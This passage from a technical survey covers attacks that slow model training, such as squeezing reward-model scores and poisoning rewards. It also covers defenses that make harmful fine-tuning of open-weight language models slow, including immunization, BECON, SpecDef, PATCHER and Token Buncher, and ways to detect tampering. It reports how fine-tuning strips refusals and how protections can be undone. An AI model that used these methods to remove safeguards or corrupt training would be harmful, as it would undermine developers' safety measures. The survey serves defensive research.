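| Imperfect model with the highest variance | 0.630 | 66% |
| Imperfect model with the lowest variance | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward. Across the five imperfect models and the squeezed version, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations rest on only six models, and the squeezed version was designed to combine perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models leveled off sooner and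 sometimes reversed, as the language model found answers that scored well without being good.

Another experiment used publicly available reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several language models with at most 3 billion. The best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much.

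None of this work concerns attackers, but squeezing the scores would suit an attacker who wanted to cause a delay, because the altered reward model would still get a perfect score on a test of accuracy. Squeezing shrinks the gaps between actions and keeps only their order, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the gaps unchanged. Two common features of training limit the attack. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores within each group, which cancels a uniform squeeze unless the scores also contain noise that doesn't shrink with them. With a KL penalty, squeezing changes the final policy as well as the speed of training. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.2, full training gives the better answer a probability of 99%. If the difference is squeezed to 0.1, that probability never rises above 62%.

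## Can a model be built so that unwanted fine-tuning is slow?

Some developers slow a model's learning on purpose, as a defense. A company that publishes a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and a little fine-tuning can stop a language model from refusing dangerous requests. One response is to release a model that learns harmful tasks slowly but remains useful and easy to train for other purposes. In this case the defender causes the delay, while the attacker wants the model to learn quickly. Because delay is the goal, researchers in this field have defined mathematical measures of training speed.

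### Why a stretched bowl takes longer to descend

Suppose a model has only two adjustable weights, x and y, and the loss is

L = ½(ax² + by²), with a ≥ b > 0

This is a bowl with its lowest point at x = y = 0. Its curvature is a along x and b along y, so its condition number is κ = a/b. Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope, which is ax in one direction and by in the other. With step size η, one step gives

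x ← (1 − ηa)x and y ← (1 − ηb)y

If η is larger than 2/a, x overshoots the minimum by more each time and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the step size for both weights. With η = 1/a, x reaches 0 in one step, but each step only multiplies y by 1 − b/a = 1 − 1/κ.

Reducing y to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps if κ = 10 and 4,603 steps if κ = 1,000. The best fixed step size, 2/(a + b), roughly halves both numbers, but κ = 1,000 still takes 100 times as many steps as κ = 10.

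### Models immunized against one task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) base a definition on this arithmetic in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They consider an attacker who keeps most of a model frozen and trains only a new last layer, which is called linear probing. The frozen part, the feature extractor, turns each input into a list of numbers for the last layer. In the simplest case, the extractor is a matrix θ, and the curvature of the attacker's loss is θᵀKθ, where K describes how the attacker's inputs vary. The defender chooses θ, and so has some control over how fast the attacker's last layer can learn.

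A model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions:

- For the harmful task, κ is much larger with the extractor than it would be on the raw inputs.
- For the useful task, κ is no larger than on the raw inputs.
- The model still performs about as well on the useful task.

A made-up example with two features shows how the first two conditions can both hold. Suppose the useful inputs vary ten times as much along the first feature as along the second, while the harmful inputs vary equally along both. Curvature grows with the square of this variation, so the condition number κ is 100 for the useful task and 1 for the harmful one. An extractor that divides the first feature by ten makes κ 1 for the useful task and 100 for the harmful one. If the inputs for both tasks varied in exactly the same way, κ would be the same for both under any extractor.

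For larger models, Zheng and colleagues train the extractor to minimize the useful task's loss plus two penalties, each with its own weight:

R_ill = 2 / (mean of σᵢ² − σ_min²), for the harmful task

R_well = ½ (σ_max² − mean of σᵢ²), for the useful task

The σᵢ are the curvatures in different directions. Reducing R_ill moves the smallest curvature away from the rest, which raises κ, and reducing R_well moves the largest closer to the rest, which lowers κ. The defender needs examples of harmful inputs but not the correct answers, since the curvature here depends only on the inputs. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either penalty moves κ in the intended direction, provided that no other direction has the same extreme curvature. They note that this guarantee may not hold when training combines the penalties with the loss.

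The tests used harmless stand-ins for the harmful task. With house data, for example, the useful task was to predict a plot's area and the "harmful" one was to predict the sale price. The relative immunization ratio in the last column is the change in κ for the harmful task divided by the change for the useful one, averaged over several runs.

| Model and harmful task | κ, harmful task | κ, useful task | Ratio |
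|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | 356 |
| Linear, handwritten digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | 70 |
| ResNet18, car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 |
| ResNet18, countries in photos | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer, car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer, countries in photos | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 |

By the formula, the attacker in the house-price test needs about 19 times as many steps. The ratio of 356 is larger than this slowdown because it also counts how much easier the useful task became. A simpler method that adjusted the two condition numbers directly scored 93 on the same test, although it raised κ for the harmful task by only about half.

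The last four rows concern deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The new last layer learned to recognize car models most slowly on the immunized networks. But ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4% in that test, a large loss for a 2.4-fold increase in κ. The vision transformer's accuracy rose slightly. The theory covers only attackers who train the last layer of a linear model, but a real attacker can usually train all the weights.

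### The same curvature from different starting points

Zheng and colleagues rely on a general version of the two-weight result. For bowl-shaped losses, the squared distance to the minimum after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that this is only an upper bound. When κ is large, the bound falls slowly, but the distance itself may fall much faster.

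The two-weight bowl shows how much faster. Take a = 1, b = 0.001 and η = 1, so that κ = 1,000:

| Start (x, y) | Size of the gradient at the start | Loss removed by the first step | Steps to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 99.9% | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2,302 |

From (1, 1), y hardly moves, but nearly all of the loss came from x. With b = 0.1, and so κ = 10, the first step from the same point removes only 93% of the loss. An attacker wants a model that performs the harmful task well, so a low loss matters more than the distance to the ideal weights.

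Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a lower bound on the loss that remains. For all but very small step sizes, it has the form

remaining excess loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) × excess loss at the start − a weighted sum of the squared gradients so far

where the excess loss is the amount above the minimum. The bound guarantees slow training only if κ is large and the gradients stay small. Nguyen and colleagues call a region with small gradients a plateau, and (0, 1) in the table lies on one. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradients computed from all the data at once, neither of which holds for a language model. The bound also depends on the gradients along the attacker's whole path, while the defender can shape them only near the released weights.

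The defender needs the steep direction as well as the plateau. If the defender divided the entire loss by 1,000, every gradient would be 1,000 times smaller, but the attacker could multiply the learning rate by 1,000 and lose no time. GRPO similarly cancels a uniform scaling-down of the reward scores. At (0, 1), the steep x direction prevents the attacker from taking larger steps along y.

A small gradient could also mean that a model has already learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by measuring the harmful score, the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flags as harmful. Before any attack, the score was 0.7% for their model and 0.8% for one with ordinary safety training.

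The BECON method trains the model to refuse harmful requests while limiting how much one small step of harmful fine-tuning would reduce the loss on harmful examples. Computing κ for a language model is impractical, so BECON instead splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups, then lowers the smallest group gradient and raises the largest.

In one test, a customer of a fine-tuning service submits 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest math problems. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with only the condition-number part of BECON, 10.4% with only the plateau part, and 3.7% with both. This result supports the objection, but results with other harmless examples are less clear. With movie reviews, the condition-number part alone reduced the score from 36.3% to 12.5%, and the full method reduced it to 11.2%. With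 news articles, the score was 13.6% with either the condition-number part alone or the full method. The condition-number part also works by changing gradients, so these tests don't cleanly separate the effect of curvature from that of a plateau. Zheng and colleagues' method, adapted to the same language model, didn't lower the harmful score at all.

In a harder test, the attacker has the model's weights and fine-tunes it only on harmful examples. The table shows the harmful score for BECON and three earlier defenses after different numbers of passes through the data.

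| Defense | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

The defenses differ greatly after five passes but hardly at all after a hundred, as expected if they only delay the attack. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". The slowdown factor is unknown because they didn't run the same attack on a model with only ordinary safety training. Booster limits the effect of a single harmful step and doesn't target the condition number, κ. It did about as well as BECON, so increasing κ may have added little here. Most of these figures come from single runs. Nguyen and colleagues did repeat the 20-pass test with RepNoise, which scored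 44% in the second run and 37% in the third.

BECON also makes the model less useful to ordinary users. Its score on a set of school science questions fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, and after harmless fine-tuning on math problems it solved 16.0% of them, compared with 18.2% without BECON.

### How far steepness can protect a model

In the two-weight bowl, the defender can also slow training by making the steep direction much steeper, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach. With Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, the best general method for bowl-shaped losses, the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows with √L, where L is the largest curvature. Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies that number by 100. This is again a worst-case guarantee, so it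 doesn't prove that every attack will be slow. But the attacker does have to keep the steps small, because larger ones diverge if the weights have any error in the steep direction.

To control L in a deep network, Rosati and colleagues prove that it is at least as large as a product of several factors. One is the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The others depend on the surrounding layers and how well they line up with that matrix. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites a model's weights to make L as large as the defender likes without changing the model's outputs.

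The first experiment measured how well earlier defenses slow an attacker who fine-tunes a model to score above 60% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge. At one learning rate, an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B passed 60% after 20 steps. Nine models that had gone through training meant to remove this knowledge took between 23 and 70 steps, or 1.2 to 3.5 times as many. These factors may overstate how well the defenses work, because the protected models started with much lower scores. A tenth model, whose developers had filtered such material out of its original training data, hadn't reached 60% after 510 steps.

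With SpecDef at a high enough setting, the attacker's training diverged within about ten steps at every learning rate tested, and the model became useless. Rosati and colleagues count this as success, although training collapsed rather than taking longer to reach the same result. In principle, an attacker could avoid the collapse by taking small enough steps. In practice, those steps can be so small that they are lost to rounding error.

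SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, so it fails the second of Zheng and colleagues' conditions. The same property would make it useful for a slowing attack, because a supplier could sell a model that gives normal answers in every test but that the buyer can't train further. Rosati and colleagues present SpecDef only as a defense, so its use in an attack is an inference.

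Under standard assumptions about neural networks, a defender can raise the largest curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues' main negative result is a proof that, for any protection of this kind, an attacker who knows what the defender has done can restore fast training. The computation this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Strengthening the protection doesn't help much, because the computation grows with the logarithm of the protection's strength. In a test on a small model, overcoming the strongest protection raised the attacker's time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

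Slow fine-tuning can stop a user from removing a model's safeguards by accident. This is a matter of safety, because nobody is trying to defeat the protection. When somebody is, the problem is one of security, and slow fine-tuning may deter attackers with little skill or money but can't stop a well-funded attacker who understands the protection.

### Rehearsing a longer attack

A defender can also prepare a model by rehearsing the attack. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, records how its weights change, and then trains the original so that it would still refuse harmful requests after the same change. Rehearsals are usually much shorter than real attacks, because earlier methods need a new rehearsal for every step of the defender's training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which uses each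 rehearsal for 1,000 training steps, and this makes longer rehearsals practical. In the paper's main experiments, the rehearsals lasted 300 steps and the real attack lasted 2,000.

The paper bounds the relative error in the direction of the defender's training, compared with the direction that would best prepare the model for the real attack. Leaving out smaller terms, the error is at most

η [ M₋ T_real + M₊ G (T_real − T_rehearsed) ]

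where T_real and T_rehearsed are the lengths of the two attacks in steps, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the size of the harmful gradients relative to the safe ones. Longer rehearsals shrink the second term. The first term remains even if the lengths match, and it grows with the length of the real attack, so the bound promises less as attacks get longer.

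Consistent with the bound, the defense improved quickly as the rehearsals grew from 50 to 300 steps. Longer rehearsals helped less, although 300 steps is still far short of 2,000. One explanation in the paper is that the attacker's data differ from the defender's, so a longer rehearsal eventually drifts from the path of the real attack.

With PATCHER, the attack made a 1.5-billion-parameter model comply with 18% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. The attacker's data in that test came from the same collection as the defender's. With data from an unrelated collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. The defense also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and preparing the model took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. The tests measured the attack's success after a fixed 2,000 steps, so they don't show whether PATCHER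 blocks an attack or only delays it.

A general weakness of immunization is that a real attacker may differ from the one the defender simulated. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) points out that the real attacker may use different data or training settings.

### Learners that produce their own data

All of these defenses assume that the attacker trains on a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, so the training data change as the model does. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that defenses designed for fixed examples work poorly against reinforcement learning. Across three models and four training algorithms, their method reduced the harmful score by 52.4%, while two earlier defenses reduced it by 2.7% and 10.1%.

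Their method lowers the model's entropy on harmful requests. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all words v

(Strictly, v ranges over tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A model with low entropy gives nearly the same refusal every time, so all its answers get the same score and an algorithm like GRPO has nothing to learn from. If the model departs from its refusal in one answer out of a thousand, only 1.6% of groups of sixteen answers contain a departure. The attacker faces the same problem as an agent that has to find the goal in a long corridor by chance. Feng and colleagues also add a mechanism that damages the model if training shifts probability toward unlikely words, so their results don't measure delay alone.

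Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, trains models to give short refusals with no detail for an attacker to reward. Harmful reinforcement learning raised the harmfulness of ordinary models' answers to between 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale within 50 steps. The protected models still scored 2 or below after 200 steps, when the test ended. The slowdown factor is therefore at least 4, but the test doesn't show whether more training would eventually have made the protected models' answers as harmful.

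Cao's test measures the time to reach a performance threshold, so it works for any learner. The size of the initial gradient also applies here, as Razin and colleagues' proof about nearly equal reward scores shows. Entropy is a rougher measure, because a model that words its refusals in a hundred different ways has high entropy, but an attacker who scores all refusals equally still has no refusal to reward over the others.

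The condition number κ is harder to use because it describes how many steps a learner needs on data it already has, not how many observations it must collect. For Q-learning with a table, it has a simple counterpart if the values the estimates move toward stay fixed. The average curvature for each entry is then the share of steps on which the agent updates it, so κ is the frequency of the most-tried state-action pair divided by that of the least-tried. This ratio is the inverse of Szepesvari's R, from the earlier bound on the speed of Q-learning.

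But this κ changes as the agent learns. With one state and two actions, an agent that explores evenly has κ = 1. Once it chooses one action 95% of the time, κ is 19. A value computed before training therefore describes only the first steps. In real Q-learning, the targets for the estimates also change, which κ doesn't capture. For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the objective isn't shaped like a simple bowl, so the formula with 1 − 1/κ provides no guarantee.

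Zheng and colleagues' immunization ratio requires fixed data for both tasks, so it can't describe a whole run of reinforcement learning. PATCHER's error bound assumes that the rehearsed and real attacks follow the same path for as long as both last, but two runs of reinforcement learning that start from the same questions soon train on different answers.

Steepness probably limits the step size in reinforcement learning too, because the limit applies at each update wherever the data came from. A model protected by SpecDef should therefore resist reinforcement learning, although Rosati and colleagues' experiments don't test this. A knowledgeable attacker could presumably overcome the protection there too, because its weakness is in the weights and not in the training data.

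## Can a learner notice or limit a deliberate delay?

The owner of a slow learner usually sees only a learning curve that rises too slowly. A hard task, a badly chosen setting and an attack can all produce the same curve, and sometimes the same data. In the two-option example with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the attacker who flips rewards at random makes the probabilities appear to be 0.52 and 0.48. An unattacked task whose options really have those probabilities produces rewards with identical statistics. No test on the recorded rewards can distinguish the two cases, so the owner needs other information.

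Slow learning also often has ordinary causes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, suggests what to check first for a range of symptoms in language models. If the reward stays at zero, it suggests checking whether the answers in each group get different marks and whether the grading program reads them correctly. If some answers earn rewards but the solve rate stays flat, the task may be too hard for the model. An attacker could also keep the reward at zero on hard problems by marking the model's rare correct answers as wrong, but none of these quick checks tests for tampering.

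### What a comparison costs

The most direct test is to train again with rewards that nobody could have altered, and compare how long each run takes to reach the same performance threshold. This at least doubles the amount of training. It also makes the original run redundant, since the owner can keep the agent trained on clean rewards. A reference run is most useful if it already exists, for instance from earlier work on the same task.

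One run of each kind isn't enough, because learning speed also depends on luck. A random seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as the starting weights and the exploratory moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot that differed only in their seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two resulting curves differed significantly in a standard test (p = 0.0016).

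*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) uses statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, to choose the number of runs. Suppose the time to threshold varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30% of the normal time. For an 80% chance of detecting a delay at the usual 5% significance level, the owner needs about 6 normal runs and 6 attacked runs if the attack adds 50% to the time, and about 140 of each if it adds 10%.

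The spread in real tasks can be larger. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% margin of error on the average final score was about 90% of that average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Even with ten seeds, it was about 30% on the hardest tasks. The spread in learning speed may differ. More seeds help to separate bad luck from a consistent delay, but they don't reveal the cause of the delay, because if an attacker slows every run, the task just looks hard.

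Checking a sample of the rewards takes less work than repeating the run. In the all-or-nothing example, the attacker falsifies 8% of the rewards. If the owner can find out what a recorded reward should have been, 36 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false reward. If the attacker falsifies only the 1% of rewards that matter, such as those for a language model's rare successes on a hard problem, the owner needs about 300 random checks on that problem for the same chance.

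When the owner can't recheck old rewards and can only collect new, trusted ones, showing that the recorded gap is too small takes about 150 trusted tries of each option. But 116 are enough to find the better option from trusted rewards alone, so the learner might as well learn from those rewards directly.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, let the learner verify some of its rewards. Their attacker sees which option the learner picked before altering its reward, and can force any learner whose regret over T rounds normally grows with log T into regret proportional to T. The expected amount of tampering grows only with log T, because a learner that settles quickly on one option rarely tries the others, and the attacker only has to falsify those few tries. Their algorithm, Secure-UCB, fully recovers from any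 such attack using a number of verified rewards that also grows with log T.

Testing with clean rewards also shows whether the agent is learning. In one of Maity and Mitra's tests, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, and the attacker sometimes replaces the penalty for falling with a large reward, so the recorded score can rise while the agent gets worse. In another, a taxi agent sometimes gets a huge penalty for completing a trip, so its score can stay low while its driving improves. To measure actual progress, Maity and Mitra froze the policy at intervals and tested it with clean rewards. For the taxi, they ran 200 test episodes after every 100 training episodes, or 160,000 test episodes for 80,000 training episodes.

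Unlike a slow learning curve alone, a difference between the recorded and clean scores for the same policy is evidence of tampering. But comparing discounted totals would not detect the backwards potential in the five-cell corridor, because that potential leaves each episode's total unchanged.

### Watching how fast each participant converges

In federated learning, the server can compare a slow participant with the others. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) use this comparison in attestedFL, a defense described in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*. It is designed for attackers who send made-up updates that stop the shared model from improving. The server keeps a history of each participant, applies three tests, and averages in only the models of participants that pass all three.

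The convergence test measures the distance between a participant's model and the shared one:

Δⱼ(t) = ‖model of participant j − shared model‖

This distance should shrink to a small, stable value for an honest participant, but it varies at random for a participant that makes up its updates. After a warm-up period, the server calculates how fast the distance has been shrinking, giving more weight to recent rounds. It compares this rate with μ − 4σ, where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation over all participants. The other tests check whether a participant's successive models point in similar directions and whether its error on a small validation set is rising.

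Al Mallah and colleagues describe a rule that excludes participants whose rate of convergence falls below μ − 4σ, but their formula accepts exactly those participants and rejects the rest. They also calculate μ and σ from the distances, not the rates. If they used the rates, the rule could never exclude anyone from a group of ten, because no value in a group that small can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. Their experiments therefore suggest that some version of the test works, but don't show which one.

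The most realistic experiment used phone location data from ten travelers in Montreal to identify how they were traveling. One or two attackers became active after round 30, 130 or 190. On average, accuracy was 41% higher with the convergence test alone than with no defense, and 50% higher with all three tests. On handwritten digits, the convergence test almost doubled accuracy, but it raised accuracy by only 1% when the attackers trained consistently toward a model of their own. With 50 participants, the defense made each round take about 2.8 times as long.

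This defense does not catch the simplest slowing attack. A free-rider of the kind Fraboni and colleagues studied returns the shared model unchanged, so its distance from that model is always zero. Al Mallah and colleagues say they don't try to detect a participant who always agrees with the shared model, because they don't consider this a successful attack. But free-riders who claim 90% of the data can make training take about ten times as long.

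Honest participants with unusual data are at greater risk of exclusion. Their own best model differs from the shared one, so the distance between the two may shrink slowly or settle at a high value. Al Mallah and colleagues accept that a server should tolerate such models, and their validation test excludes a participant only if its error rises, not if it fails to improve. But their convergence test compares each participant with the group, and Al Mallah and colleagues don't report how often the defense excluded honest participants. In the digit and photograph experiments, every participant had a copy of the same training set, so none had unusual data. The Montreal travelers had different data, but the results include only the shared model's accuracy.

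### A race between fast and slow layers

A learner can also try to tolerate tampering without detecting it, but defenses designed for steering attacks don't necessarily limit a delay. The defense in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker has made a target policy look best, and guarantees a minimum true return for the policy the agent adopts instead. Under a pure slowing attack, the policy that eventually looks best really is best, and the guarantee doesn't cover how long the agent takes to find it.

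Active arm elimination, which drops options once they look clearly worse, can permanently drop the best option if an attacker corrupts its opening rounds. If the owner knows a limit C on the total corruption, they can widen the margin of error around each average by C/n after n tries. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the method then keeps the best option with high probability. But it may need an extra 6C/gap² tries to drop a worse option, even if nobody attacks. With C = 200 and a gap of 0.2, that is 30,000 extra tries.

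Their main algorithm doesn't need to know C. It runs about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination, called layers, where T is the number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so layer 8 runs in one round out of 256. (Layer 1 gets the small probability left over.)
2. The chosen layer tries whichever of its remaining options it has tried least, and uses the reward to update only its own average.
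3. If one option's average now exceeds another's by more than their combined margins of error, the layer drops the worse one.
4. All faster layers drop that option too.

If the chosen layer has no options left, the algorithm picks one from the fastest layer that still has some.

The slow layers are reliable because they run rarely. The attacker has to alter the rewards without knowing which layer will run, so a layer that runs in one round out of C receives about one unit of the total corruption on average. With high probability it receives no more than about log T units, and an extra term in each layer's margin of error covers this. Such a layer keeps the best option and eventually drops the others, and step 4 corrects any faster layers that the attacker has misled.

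The slow layer needs about log(T)/gap² tries to drop a worse option, and collecting them takes about C times as many rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most on the order of

Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ(a) × log(KT/δ), summed over every worse option a

where K is the number of options and Δ(a) is the gap between option a and the best one. Since every wrong choice has a cost, a limit on regret also limits how often the learner chooses badly.

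That limit can be loose. Suppose that in the all-or-nothing example the attacker turns two-thirds of the better option's successes into failures for the first 500 rounds. The total corruption is about 200, so layer 8 is slow enough to be safe. Even if layer 8 needed only the 232 tries from the earlier calculation, collecting them would take about 59,000 rounds. Faster layers may find the better option sooner, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. A learner that alternated between the options would recover from the same attack after about 1,600 rounds. The layers protect against losing the best option permanently, and they let the algorithm try worse options less often than alternating would when nobody attacks. Even without an attack, though, its regret bound is larger than a standard method's by a factor of about log T, which is about 14 for a million rounds.

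*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* improves on the layered algorithm's bound, which multiplies C by 1/Δ(a). The new bound instead adds a term on the order of KC to the ordinary regret. The method never drops an option. It divides the run into periods of increasing length and uses only the previous period's rewards to decide how often to try each option, so early corruption soon stops mattering. But the constants in the proof are so large that, with two options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the method tries each option about 10,600 times in the first period alone. Like other bounds proportional to C, this bound and the layered algorithm's are too loose to help against an attacker who changes every reward slightly.

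*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the layers to tasks with many states, where simple elimination fails because its regret can grow exponentially with episode length. Here C counts the corrupted episodes, and the attacker may change both the rewards and where actions lead. The regret bound contains a term that grows with C². If an attacker tampers a little in every episode, C equals the number of episodes and the bound is useless.

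### Q-learning with a floor on its error

Maity and Mitra's versions of Q-learning allow for corrupted rewards throughout training. In the 2024 version, the learner stores every reward it has received for each state-action pair. It uses half of them to set high and low cutoffs, then averages the other half after moving any value beyond a cutoff to that cutoff. The Q-learning update uses this trimmed mean instead of the latest reward. Because the trimmed mean can occasionally be far off, the algorithm also limits its size. The 2024 version assumes a simulator that gives a reward for every pair at every step, while the 2025 version works for an agent that tries one pair at a time.

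For the 2025 version, the largest error in the table after T steps is, with high probability, at most on the order of

E₀/T + σ·log T·√(log(|S||A|T/δ)) / (λ^(3/2)·(1 − γ)^(5/2)·√T) + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

E₀ is the starting error, σ is a bound on the size and spread of the true rewards, λ is the share of steps on which the least-tried pair comes up, ε is the share of corrupted rewards, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The terms containing T shrink as training continues, but the last term is a constant floor.

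The floor is a lasting error, not a delay, because the corrupted data can fit two different tasks equally well. Suppose there is one state with one action, γ = 0.9, and the attacker controls a random 1% of the rewards. In task A, the true reward is always 0, and the attacker changes 99% of the rewards they control to 10. In task B, the true reward is 10 on 1% of steps and 0 otherwise, and the attacker changes all the rewards they control to 0. In both tasks, the learner sees a reward of 10 on 0.99% of steps and 0 on the rest. The true value of the state is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

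The proof of Maity and Mitra's lower bound uses a similar pair of tasks. For any method and any amount of data, some task and attack make the error at least on the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1/4. This matches the floor in their upper bound except for the factor 1/λ. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) found the same pattern for a learner that only estimates the value of a fixed policy. They prove that its squared error falls roughly as 1/T to a floor on the order of ε, and that no method can avoid such a floor.

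If the floor is less than half the smallest action gap, the agent can still learn the right policy, and the attack only delays it. The share of corrupted rewards may have to be very small for this to hold. If the corridor's rewards were noisy, with σ = 1, the share would have to be below about 1 in 14,000, even ignoring λ and the constants in the bound. With no noise there is no floor. Maity and Mitra point out that the median of each pair's rewards is then exactly right once most of them are true.

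A finite-time bound like this one limits the delay as well as the final error, whereas Zhang and colleagues' safety threshold covers only the final policy. But the delay it allows can be long. The 2025 algorithm begins with a waiting period in which it treats every reward as zero, to ensure it has enough data on each state-action pair. For a task with six such pairs, like the corridor, a run of a million steps and a 1% chance of failure, this period lasts at least 7,800 steps. An ordinary Q-learning agent needs about 8 episodes to learn the corridor without an attack. The waiting period has the same effect as an attacker who hides the goal's reward, and it delays learning even if nobody attacks.

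### Assumptions about the attack budget

These guarantees depend on assumptions that an attacker trying to slow learning may violate. The 2024 algorithm must be given ε, which has to be below 1/16, and the corrupted share must stay within ε at every point in the run. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attack that corrupts any of the first 16 rounds, including one concentrated at the start. The 2025 version allows any ε below 1/2 and needs only an upper bound on it, but it assumes that the rewards the attacker can corrupt are chosen at random.

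Outside these limits, a robust method can make a delay worse. An attacker who hides the first thirty goal rewards in the corridor delays ordinary Q-learning by about 120 episodes. A learner that uses the median of its rewards would estimate the goal's reward as zero until its sixty-first arrival, when true rewards would first outnumber the thirty false zeros, so the delay would be about 240 episodes.

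The theory for both algorithms also assumes that the rewards don't affect which actions the learner tries. The 2025 version relies on a fixed exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Many of the longest delays described earlier happen because false rewards keep the learner away from the states it needs to learn about. These error bounds don't cover such attacks.
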